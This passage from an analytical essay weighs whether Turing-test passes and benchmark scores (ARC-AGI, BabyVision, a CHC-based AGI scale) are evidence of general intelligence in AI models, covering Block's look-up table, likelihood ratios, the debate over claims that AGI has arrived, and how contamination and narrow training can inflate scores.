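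Tasks that require more than naming an object show a similar gap. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave models and people six tests of reading charts and graphs, and compared their patterns of errors. To estimate the highest agreement possible, the researchers repeatedly split the human participants in half and measured how well the two halves' errors matched. On the questions that the models answered validly, every model's errors matched people's far less well than that on all six tests.

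The newest models have come closer to people in describing everyday scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) sorts the errors in ten years of machine-written picture descriptions into types, such as missing an object, misidentifying it, inventing one, or misunderstanding what is happening. In recent multimodal language models, the only type that remained statistically significant was relying on different parts of the picture from the ones people use. This type had the least effect on how closely a model's description matched a person's, so a model can now describe a picture much as a person would while relying on different parts of it.

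## Whether passing an imitation test is evidence of general intelligence

In the San Diego experiment, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. General intelligence would explain this result, but so would a talent for imitation and little else. Philosophers were debating how to distinguish the two long before any machine did well enough on an imitation test to make the question practical.

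### What Turing claimed for the game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether some imaginable digital computer could do well in the imitation game, but he did not define thinking as success in the game. His question replaced "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He also thought it absurd to settle that original question by surveying how people use the words.

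Turing considered the objection that a machine might think and still fail the test. A person pretending to be a computer would be exposed by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think so differently from people that judges always spot it. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did succeed. He therefore treated a pass as much stronger evidence than a failure.

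Turing also predicted that by about 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. GPT-4.5 and Llama both met that standard in San Diego with either prompt, about 25 years later than he predicted, while GPT-4o and ELIZA did not. Llama's 405 billion parameters, at the usual 16 bits each, take up about 6,500 times the storage he predicted.

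Turing expected such a machine to learn most of what it knew, and proposed starting with a simple "child machine" and teaching it. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, argues that language models have vindicated this proposal. In a 1951 text that Gonçalves quotes, Turing says that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but that this would not prove much. The machine would expose itself by repeating its errors, and nobody could argue it out of them. Turing thought it would be much more impressive if a comparatively simple machine became elaborate through experience.

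Transformers fit this description fairly well. Their basic design is simple, and nearly everything they can do comes from training. Gonçalves adds that some of their abilities appear only at a certain scale, and relates this to Turing's comparison of a mind to an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but above a critical size it grows. But Gonçalves also notes that transformers learn inefficiently and use a great deal of power, whereas Turing took the low-energy brain of a child as his model. In 1946 Turing complained of the habit of "solving one's difficulties by means of much equipment rather than by thought". He later called the gap between machine and brain "largely a quantitative matter", but warned that people might have enough capacity and still not find the right program.

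Gonçalves is right that the success of transformers supports learning over hand-programming, but it is less clear that the San Diego result is the pass Turing had in mind. Turing expected a taught machine to pick up human fallibility naturally, without "special coaching". GPT-4.5 sounded like an AI until researchers gave it a persona, and the Canterbury team told GPT-4-Turbo to make grammatical mistakes. Both instructions are coaching, although some of it only reverses earlier coaching by developers, who train chat models to sound like helpful assistants.

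### Block's look-up table

The best-known argument against the test comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which starts by objecting that judges can be unreliable. They can be too strict, rejecting an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or too gullible. For example, the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block thinks it would be silly if a machine's intelligence depended on how gullible its questioners were.

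Block therefore removes the judge and considers a better definition, on which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The machine must be able to answer even the questions that no judge happened to ask. Block argues that a machine could have this capacity and still not be intelligent.

The counterexample is a machine that only looks things up. Imagine that people list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense, and store the list in a computer. After each remark, the computer finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and gives the next line. The argument then runs as follows:

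1. Such a machine is logically possible, because there are only finitely many conversations of limited length.
2. Within its time limit, it would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed.
3. It would not be intelligent, because it only retrieves replies that intelligent people chose in advance.
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

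Block accepts that something could be intelligent without processing information the way humans do. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians who behaved like us were intelligent just because their psychology turned out to be quite different. In his view, the table fails because it only retrieves stored responses, not because it differs from a human brain. Showing that a language model works differently from a person is therefore not enough to put it in the same class as the table.

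Someone who accepts premise 3 can still dispute what follows from it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence. Turing's remark about a machine that repeats its mistakes also suggests this. A defender of Block can answer that the people who compile the table could include sensible responses to correction, as long as the conversation stays within the limit.

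### How big the table would have to be

In the five-minute San Diego games, the judge typically sent each witness about four messages. Suppose that each message has ten words and that the judge has about ten plausible choices for each word. This is a cautious assumption, because at 5.5 characters per word, including the space, it amounts to about 0.6 bits per character, the bottom of Shannon's range for English.

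The table must then contain replies to 10¹⁰ possible first messages and to 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of four. Llama has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, so the table would have roughly 2.5 × 10²⁸ entries per parameter. The difference in size is even greater because each entry is a whole reply, while a parameter is a single number.

Some judges typed random letters, so the look-up table would need even more entries. There are 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, about 141 trillion, which is roughly 350 times Llama's parameter count. One short rule, such as asking what the judge means whenever a message isn't in English, would cover nearly all of them, but a machine that uses such a rule is no longer a pure look-up table.

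The computer scientist Stuart Shieber gave a general version of this reply. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and Gonçalves reports Shieber's estimate that a memory as large as the known universe could hold a table for less than a minute of conversation. Any physically possible machine that keeps up a varied conversation for longer than that must therefore work out at least some of its replies from something more compact than a list.

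However, Shieber's reply is weaker when the judge's questions are less varied. Suppose instead that the judge sends four five-word messages, with only three likely choices for each word. The table would then have 3²⁰ entries, about 3.5 billion, and at fifty bytes per reply it would fit on a laptop. Real small talk is less predictable than that, but changing only the judge's messages reduced the estimated table size by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

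Block's lookup table only has to be logically possible, so his claim that intelligence is more than giving the right replies holds even if the table is too large to build. But the table gives little reason to doubt any particular machine, because no machine that handles varied questions can be a lookup table. The serious alternative to general intelligence is something between the two, such as a system that combines many memorised answers, skilled imitation of style and rules that work only for familiar questions, which Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out.

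### Searching questions and small talk

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that a sufficiently probing test would expose any machine that had not lived a human life. He proposed questions that require quick judgements rather than facts, such as rating the made-up word "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal. People answer from a lifetime of associations they could never list. A machine without a human body and upbringing would answer differently however intelligent it was, so in French's view the test detects human intelligence rather than intelligence in general.

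The philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended the test five years earlier. He argued that a judge who can ask about anything, and can combine topics in ways nobody has prepared for, will soon find the limits of a machine that relies only on tricks. He thought a machine that passed an unrestricted test with good questions would be able to do many other things that require intelligence, but warned that weaker versions of the test would prove much less.

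These positions are compatible. French worries that intelligent machines would fail the test, while Dennett claims that unintelligent machines wouldn't pass it. Both are talking about tests with probing questions, but the San Diego judges asked few of these and mostly made small talk. GPT-4.5's pass therefore neither refutes French nor provides the evidence Dennett wanted.

It does count against a simpler form of French's objection, that questions about human experience will expose a machine that has none. Those questions were among the least effective at exposing the machine. French's own questions were subtler, and there is some evidence that he was right about associations. In the six-task study, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples was better than human judges at telling a machine's word associations from a person's.

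Five minutes of small talk mainly bears out Dennett's warning about easy versions of the test.

### A pass as a likelihood ratio

These arguments all concern how likely various machines are to pass. Let G be the hypothesis that a machine is generally intelligent, and I the hypothesis that it is only a good imitator. If these are the only two possibilities, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

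P(G | pass) / P(I | pass) = [P(G) / P(I)] × [P(pass | G) / P(pass | I)]

where the vertical bar means "given". The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a pass is if the machine is generally intelligent than if it only imitates well. A ratio of 1 would make the pass worthless as evidence, even if every generally intelligent machine passed.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. It starts from a 20% probability that the machine is generally intelligent.

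| Invented figures | Five minutes of small talk | An hour of searching questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a generally intelligent machine passes | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a good imitator passes | 50% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.6 | 20 |
| Probability of general intelligence after a pass | 29% | 83% |
| Probability of general intelligence after a fail | 9% | 13% |

The right-hand column shows the case where French is correct that most intelligent machines would fail a searching test. Passing that test is still far better evidence of intelligence than passing the easy one, because hardly any imitators would pass the searching test. Failing the searching test is weaker evidence against intelligence than failing the easy one.

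Nobody knows the true figures. The chance that a good imitator passes is especially hard to estimate, because ELIZA is a poor imitator and researchers have no set of excellent imitators that everyone agrees are not intelligent. Still, there are two reasons to think that the ratio is low for a short chat. First, the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing its parameters, so judging intelligence by win rate would mean giving the same network two very different scores. Second, pretraining rewards a model for continuing text as its human writer did, which is close to rewarding imitation, and this raises the chance that a model passes without being generally intelligent.

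The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point using fruit as an example, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In a grocery shop, a quick look is usually enough to tell that something grew on a plant. It would not be enough if you knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit and that you might be looking at some of it. How an object came about affects how likely it is to be a convincing imitation.

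Fluent conversation may also be a much weaker sign of other abilities in a machine than in a person. Someone who chats fluently can usually also remember last week, learn the rules of a card game and notice when a plan has gone wrong, because these abilities tend to occur together in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others.

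### The claim that general intelligence is already here

Weak evidence of several kinds can add up, and the most prominent recent argument from behaviour relies on this. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They use a common informal definition, under which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

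They judge machines as we judge other people, by their behavior, and don't treat any single test as decisive. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes Turing-test performance, basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the authors don't require because very few people achieve it. They hold that the leading models have reached the two lower tiers.

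This is a much better argument than one from the Turing test alone, since the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. If three independent results each had a ratio of 3, for example, their combined ratio would be 27. But if all three results have the same cause, such as training on a great deal of similar material, together they may be little stronger as evidence than one of them. The strength of the combined evidence therefore depends on whether the models also succeed at tasks their training did not prepare them for. We seldom have to ask this about people, because no one has read nearly as much text as the models were trained on.

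Chen and colleagues answer a series of objections, mostly by arguing that critics demand more of machines than of people. They argue that hallucinations don't rule out general intelligence, because people also have false memories and assert them confidently. They say that having a picture of the world, which critics say models lack, requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. They grant that models don't form independent goals, but think an oracle that answered accurately, and only when asked, would still be intelligent. They also don't think intelligence requires a body, because people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

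Daniel Story, on Daily Nous, argues that the authors change their standard when they discuss bodies. They define general intelligence by the tasks people can do, but then call it anthropocentric to count the tasks that need a body. The alien on the radio might well be intelligent without meeting their definition. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly argues that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Kenny Easwaran, also on Daily Nous, doubts that there is a single scale of generality. He thinks some animals, corporations and neural networks have ranges of ability so different from ours that neither they nor we are more general. If he is right, a model may be broadly capable without being at any definite "human level".

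Will Conner objects to the example of an oracle that is intelligent but has no goals. On one plausible view, a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. To call the oracle intelligent is to reject this view without arguing against it. Conner also thinks the example of Hawking doesn't address the usual worry about bodies, which is that intelligence requires adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. Hawking did that all his life. A machine could get such feedback without a human body, so this objection applies to models that only answer questions, not to all machines.

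### Whether minds and models are comparable black boxes

Several replies object to judging machines as we judge people. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) denies that human minds and language models are comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, and we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation. But people built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction, which Vannacci considers enough to explain what they do. On this view, establishing that a system has general intelligence would require showing that the known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

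Vannacci is right about the asymmetry, for the same reason that Maudlin is right about fruit. Training on human text is a rival explanation of human-like output, and we have no such explanation for people. But no physical system could meet Vannacci's standard. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained everything the brain does by its known mechanism. "Token prediction" is also the task a network trains on, not the method it learns. One network might complete a sum by adding and another by recalling similar sums, and both would be predicting tokens. Developers can read every parameter of a model and still not know which method it uses. Leon Bergen says of such systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

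Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accept that models often produce the same outputs as people but argue that the processes behind them differ. They give the example of pigeons that learned to sort photographs, including new ones, by whether they showed people, which doesn't imply flexible reasoning. Their evidence about language models concerns the reliability of news sources. Models often reached the same verdicts as human evaluators but used different criteria, and where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. This difference matters for general intelligence, but the researchers found it by looking at behaviour more closely, so it is a better argument for harder tests than for giving up on behavioural evidence.

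The argument from mechanism alone is weaker. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model's output as a random walk on a graph, moving from one token to the next with learned probabilities. They argue that scale refines the probabilities without changing the kind of process. But each probability depends on the whole conversation so far, so each point on the graph has to be a whole conversation, and there are about as many of those as there are entries in Block's table. A network is far too small to store the probabilities for all of them, so it has to compute them. The random-walk description leaves out this computation, which is where any understanding would have to be.

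Maudlin uses Block's table against the definition in the *Nature* comment. A large enough table could do any task that a person can do through a keyboard, so doing the tasks can't be what intelligence is. This is a correct objection to the definition, but a much weaker one to Chen and colleagues' inference, which treats behaviour as evidence. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs need not be bigger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment to functionalism, the view that mental states consist in their causal roles. The inference doesn't depend on functionalism either, because one can take behaviour as a sign of intelligence without any view of what intelligence is made of.

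A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* asks what exactly would be intelligent. It could be the network, a company's product or a single conversation. The persona affected GPT-4.5's test results, so anyone who claims that "GPT-4.5" is or isn't intelligent has to specify which system they mean, including its instructions.

The hardest objection for the comment to answer is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who got there in a year. Elisa Freschi, on Daily Nous, answers that the difference in data is so great that a baby and a model are probably not learning in the same way. The chess reply is sound if general intelligence means having skills. But if it means skill at acquiring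 new skills, as Chollet defines it, the chess example supports the objection, because the player who needed only a year is more intelligent.

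## How the same kinds of model do on tests of general ability

Chollet defines intelligence as skill at acquiring new skills, and in 2019 he built a test based on that definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. It is a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one helps little with the next, and none requires language or facts about the world. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the test and has added two harder versions.

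Judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the person in 73% of their games. In March 2025, the month when that result was first released, ARC Prize (2025) published the model's scores on two sets of puzzles. GPT-4.5 solved only 10.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 0.0% of those in ARC-AGI-2, while the average human tester solved 64.2% and 60%.

### A small ARC puzzle

Each task shows the solver a few pairs of grids, usually two to five, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then produce the exact output for a new grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use up to ten colours (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). The task below is an invented, much smaller example with one row of six cells. The letters stand for red, blue, green and yellow, and the dots are black cells.

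| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R R R · B · | R R R · · · |
| Example 2 | G · B B · · | · · B B · · |
| Example 3 | B B · G G G | · · · G G G |
| Test | Y Y Y · R R | ? |

The first example fits several rules, such as that blue always disappears, that only the block on the left survives, or that only the longest block does. In the second example blue survives and the block on the left disappears, which rules out the first two. Two other rules still fit both examples. One erases single cells, and the other ranks red above blue and blue above green. The third example contradicts both, because a block of two cells disappears and green survives instead of blue. That leaves the longest-block rule, which gives the answer Y Y Y · · ·, even though yellow is new and red survived the only other time it appeared.

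Most people would see this in a few seconds without noticing that any number of other rules fit the three examples, including one that changes only these exact rows. Someone who settles on the longest block has an inductive bias towards rules about objects and their sizes. ARC's designers assume that solvers already have this kind of "core knowledge", which includes counting, simple geometry such as symmetry, and the idea that objects persist. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed that people are born with systems for representing objects, space, numbers and agents. A transformer has no such systems built in, so ARC tests whether training can make up for their absence.

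ARC-AGI-2 includes tasks in which several rules interact. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one, or the rule changes with the context. A harder version of the invented task might require the solver to keep the longest block when the row starts with a black cell and the shortest block when it doesn't. In early 2025, ARC Prize found that the reasoning models of the time could consistently discover a single rule that applied to the whole grid, but had trouble when several rules interacted.

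### Reading GPT-4.5's two results together

GPT-4.5 easily passed a five-minute Turing-style chat test but solved only a tenth of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. If general intelligence means the ability to learn new things, GPT-4.5 comes close to being a good imitator without it. Passing such a chat test is therefore weak evidence of the ability that ARC measures.

The gap between GPT-4.5 and people is smaller than some of the published figures suggest. At least two testers solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize often reports as a human score of 100%. The figure could not have been lower, because the designers removed any task that fewer than two people had solved. The 407 testers succeeded in 62% of their 13,405 attempts at individual test grids, including many grids that didn't make it into the final set. For the final tasks, Chollet and colleagues give success rates of 66% or 75%, depending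 on how they combine the attempts. The human average for ARC-AGI-1 also comes from public tasks, which seem to be easier than the hidden ones the models faced.

The designers also looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Failing such tasks shows that a model lacks something most people have, but not how much of human ability it lacks. People would look equally bad on a test of multiplying ten-digit numbers. A language model also usually receives each grid as rows of digits, so cells that touch vertically may be far apart in its input. Most people would find the puzzles harder in that form.

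*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC test, describes a large study of human solvers that found no correlation between how difficult a task was for people and how difficult it was for AI systems. The survey treats this as evidence that people and AI systems use different methods. If they do, a model that matches the average person's ARC score may not have the average person's ability.

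### How quickly the gap closed

| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | late 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | about 92% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | best model tested | March 2026 | below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

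For its first five years, ARC-AGI-1 looked like strong evidence against scaling. Developers scaled up base language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, according to Chollet and colleagues, while the best score by any method stayed at around 34%. Then OpenAI tested a preview of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

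The gap returned for a while with ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the public version of OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first test at its medium setting, but no more than 3% on the second. ARC's designers treat scores below 5% as noise. In ARC Prize's 2025 contest, which limited each entry to about $50 of computation, the best entry reached 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest verified score, about 92%, according to *August 2026* (2026), a survey of model rankings by the marketing agency Green Flag Digital.

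The third version replaces the puzzles with short games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions the player needs. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. Skill at the earlier puzzles did not carry over. GPT-5.5 had scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 0.43% on the games and that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

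Half a year after the ARC-AGI-3 games appeared, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on them. ARC Prize reports this score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using its standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, the score rose to 99.9%. The news site EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both scores at the end of October.

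The number of actions Astra took may matter more than its score. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people, even after they learned to finish the games. It had tested about 500 members of the public and set the standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of the levels. This counts against Bennett's objection about sample efficiency, because Astra learned from less experience than a typical person, at least on these games.

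That count covers only experience within the game. It leaves out what Astra learned in training and what the human player learned growing up, but critics of scaling are usually talking about the amount of training data. Astra was also expensive. Its run on the standard harness cost about $26,000, whereas ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The scores don't show that size was responsible, because developers changed their training methods, the computation used per answer and the harness over the same period.

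### Puzzles from children's books

ARC's grids require little perception because every cell is clearly one colour. Ordinary pictures require more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions about images, but *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preview version of the same model scored 49.7% on puzzles that children solve.

BabyVision is based on textbooks for children under 12 and on standard tests of visual development. Its 388 questions require very little language and include following one line through a tangle, finding two identical shapes among near-copies, and counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. Gemini had the highest score of any model, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. No model got more than 20.5% of the block-counting questions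 right, and the adults got all of them right. Models did better when a pattern followed a definite rule, such as rotation, where the best score was 70%.

Earlier tests had shown the same weakness. Chen and colleagues cite BLINK, a 2024 test of classic vision problems on which people scored 95.7% and leading models did far worse, and MMVP, on which models confused pictures with obvious differences. They also cite a study in which models scored 42.9% on MMMU without seeing the images. Part of a high MMMU score therefore reflects knowledge and clues in the text, which may explain how such models do so well on it.

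BabyVision is best known for the claim that most of the models did worse than three-year-olds. That claim rests on a shorter test of 20 questions, which the researchers gave to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini beat the average three-year-old but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only about four questions, and all the children came from one school. The comparison with adults is much more reliable because the adults took the full test.

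Chen and colleagues think that models fail because they turn pictures into words. In one puzzle, lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to bins of different colours. Gemini described each line's route in words, lost track at a crossing and swapped two of the bins. The explanation fits the individual errors well, but if words were the whole problem, a model that could draw its answer should do better. The researchers tested image generators on 280 of the questions. The best scored 18.3%, and none solved a single maze. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the scoring was different and image generators have weaknesses of their own. But it suggests that part of the problem arises before the model puts anything into words.

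Larger models did better, though not by much. Within Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, the versions that reason before answering scored as follows.

| Parameters | BabyVision score |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.6% |
| 8 billion | 13.1% |
| 32 billion | 17.4% |
| 235 billion | 22.2% |

The largest model has 59 times as many parameters as the smallest and scored 7.6 points higher. The effect was weaker still across families, where a model with 7 billion parameters scored 15.1%, only about four points less than one with 241 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that progress may require new architectures or training methods. Their figures suggest that increasing size alone raises scores slowly, but four models from one family can't rule out that more or better visual data would be enough. Gemini scored more than twice as high as the largest Qwen model, but Google doesn't publish Gemini's size, so nobody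 outside the company can say how much of the difference is due to scale.

BabyVision's results date from January 2026. They are a poor guide to what models could do by the autumn, because scores on another test, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 3% to about 92% in fifteen months. BabyVision does show that a model can answer university-level questions before it has mastered skills that most children have by the time they start school. People develop these abilities in the opposite order. Within their first few months, long before they can talk, infants follow moving objects and expect hidden ones to still exist.

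### Ten abilities instead of one

ARC and BabyVision each test for a particular weakness. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) drew on tests of human intelligence to try to measure general intelligence as a whole. They started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data about which mental abilities vary together. Each of the ten abilities on their scale is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

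| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding information in mind) | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
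| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two and a half years, but the gains were uneven. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 extra points. Three abilities did not improve at all, and one of them, storing new memories, stayed at zero. To score on it, a system would have to, for example, recall the gist of a story some time later, or apply a correction in future without a reminder. A person who cannot form new memories could still hold a pleasant five-minute conversation, so this weakness would probably not show in most Turing tests.

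Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores, so strength in mathematics can make up for a zero in long-term memory. If they had multiplied the scores, as in a geometric mean, both models would have a total of zero. Adding makes sense if general intelligence is a matter of breadth, but multiplying makes more sense if each ability is indispensable. The psychological theory doesn't settle which is right, because it describes how abilities vary among people, and very few people have a profile anything like GPT-5's.

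*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, makes a broader criticism of this kind. It accepts that the underlying theory is well established and that the researchers can't change it to suit themselves. But they still have to choose how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the abilities and what kind of memory to allow. The choice of memory could greatly affect the result, since a tester who lets a model save notes and search them later might give it some credit for long-term memory, while one who starts every conversation afresh would give it none. The paper also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether doing well when prompted is enough.

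The framework has some advantages over an ordinary benchmark. It describes the abilities to test without fixing a list of questions, so testers can replace leaked questions. It also tests for the abilities of one educated adult, not the combined knowledge of all experts, and leaves out physical skills and economic value. But people have to do the assessment by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. The 57% total therefore describes a model from 2025 and doesn't show how far current models still have to go.

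### What a saturated benchmark shows

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Several things other than general ability can produce such scores.

Contamination can inflate a model's score. It happens when the answers are in the model's training data. For this reason, ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it comes from its own hidden tasks. Scores on public tasks are weaker evidence of ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026, but anyone can play those games while they build a system. Information about hidden tasks can also leak. ARC Prize and its predecessors used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in four competitions and gave entrants an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Entrants could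 learn a little from each score about what worked, and so adjust their systems to those particular tasks without seeing them.

A system can also solve tasks in ways that the test's designers hadn't intended. When Chollet and colleagues pooled all the entries to the 2020 competition, they found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, mostly by having a computer try huge numbers of candidate programs. Such a search needs very little of the efficient reasoning that the test was supposed to measure. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed tasks that could be solved this way.

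Narrow training is harder to detect, because practice is legitimate. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which ARC Prize provides for that purpose. The preview scored 75.7% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but ARC Prize estimated that it would score only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The two tests use the same format and require the same core knowledge, and ordinary people do about equally well on both. If the first score had measured a general ability to learn new rules, the drop should have been much smaller.

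A model can give a correct answer without understanding the rule behind it. *PotARCin* (2026) added five exercises to each ARC task, which test whether a model can define the rule, classify examples, generate new ones, edit them and run the rule in reverse. On the 400 public training tasks from ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting produced the right grid 84.2% of the time but passed all five exercises on only 46.6% of tasks. Some drop is expected, because five exercises give a solver five chances to slip. If failures on the separate exercises had been independent, the model would have passed all five on only 34% of tasks, so its successes tended to occur together, as one would expect if it often had the rule. Its results on the other set of tasks, P-ARC, are more worrying. It produced the right grid only 31% of the time and passed all five exercises on 6% of tasks. Those tasks may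 be harder, or the model may have done better on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks because they have been public since 2019.

Low scores can mislead too, because a benchmark score, like a win rate in a Turing test, reflects a network together with its settings. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and it did better with reasoning switched off than at the low setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. The general complaint is fair, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score.

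When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games are narrow in scope, behave the same way every time and have fixed goals, unlike most problems outside a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that other researchers attribute the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism applies better to the 99.9% result than to the result on the standard harness, which is the same for every developer. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and EconoTimes points out that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of such work.

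ARC Prize's March 2025 announcement included a chart of scores titled "Scale is Not Enough", and the organisation said that AGI needed new ideas. The best models then rose from almost nothing to about 92% on ARC-AGI-2 in less than a year and a half, and made most of the same gain on ARC-AGI-3 in six months, so the next low score will probably not be a permanent barrier. But each time, systems that had done well on one version failed almost completely on the next, which people do not do. A high score is therefore weak evidence of abilities the test left out.

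In the same announcement, ARC Prize said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. By that standard, AGI gets closer as such tests become harder to write. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself, neither of which most people would find easy. This change may be a sign that simple puzzles the best models can't solve are becoming scarce, although BabyVision still included hundreds of them, in the style of children's textbooks, at the start of 2026.

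## What learning theory says about models with little built-in structure

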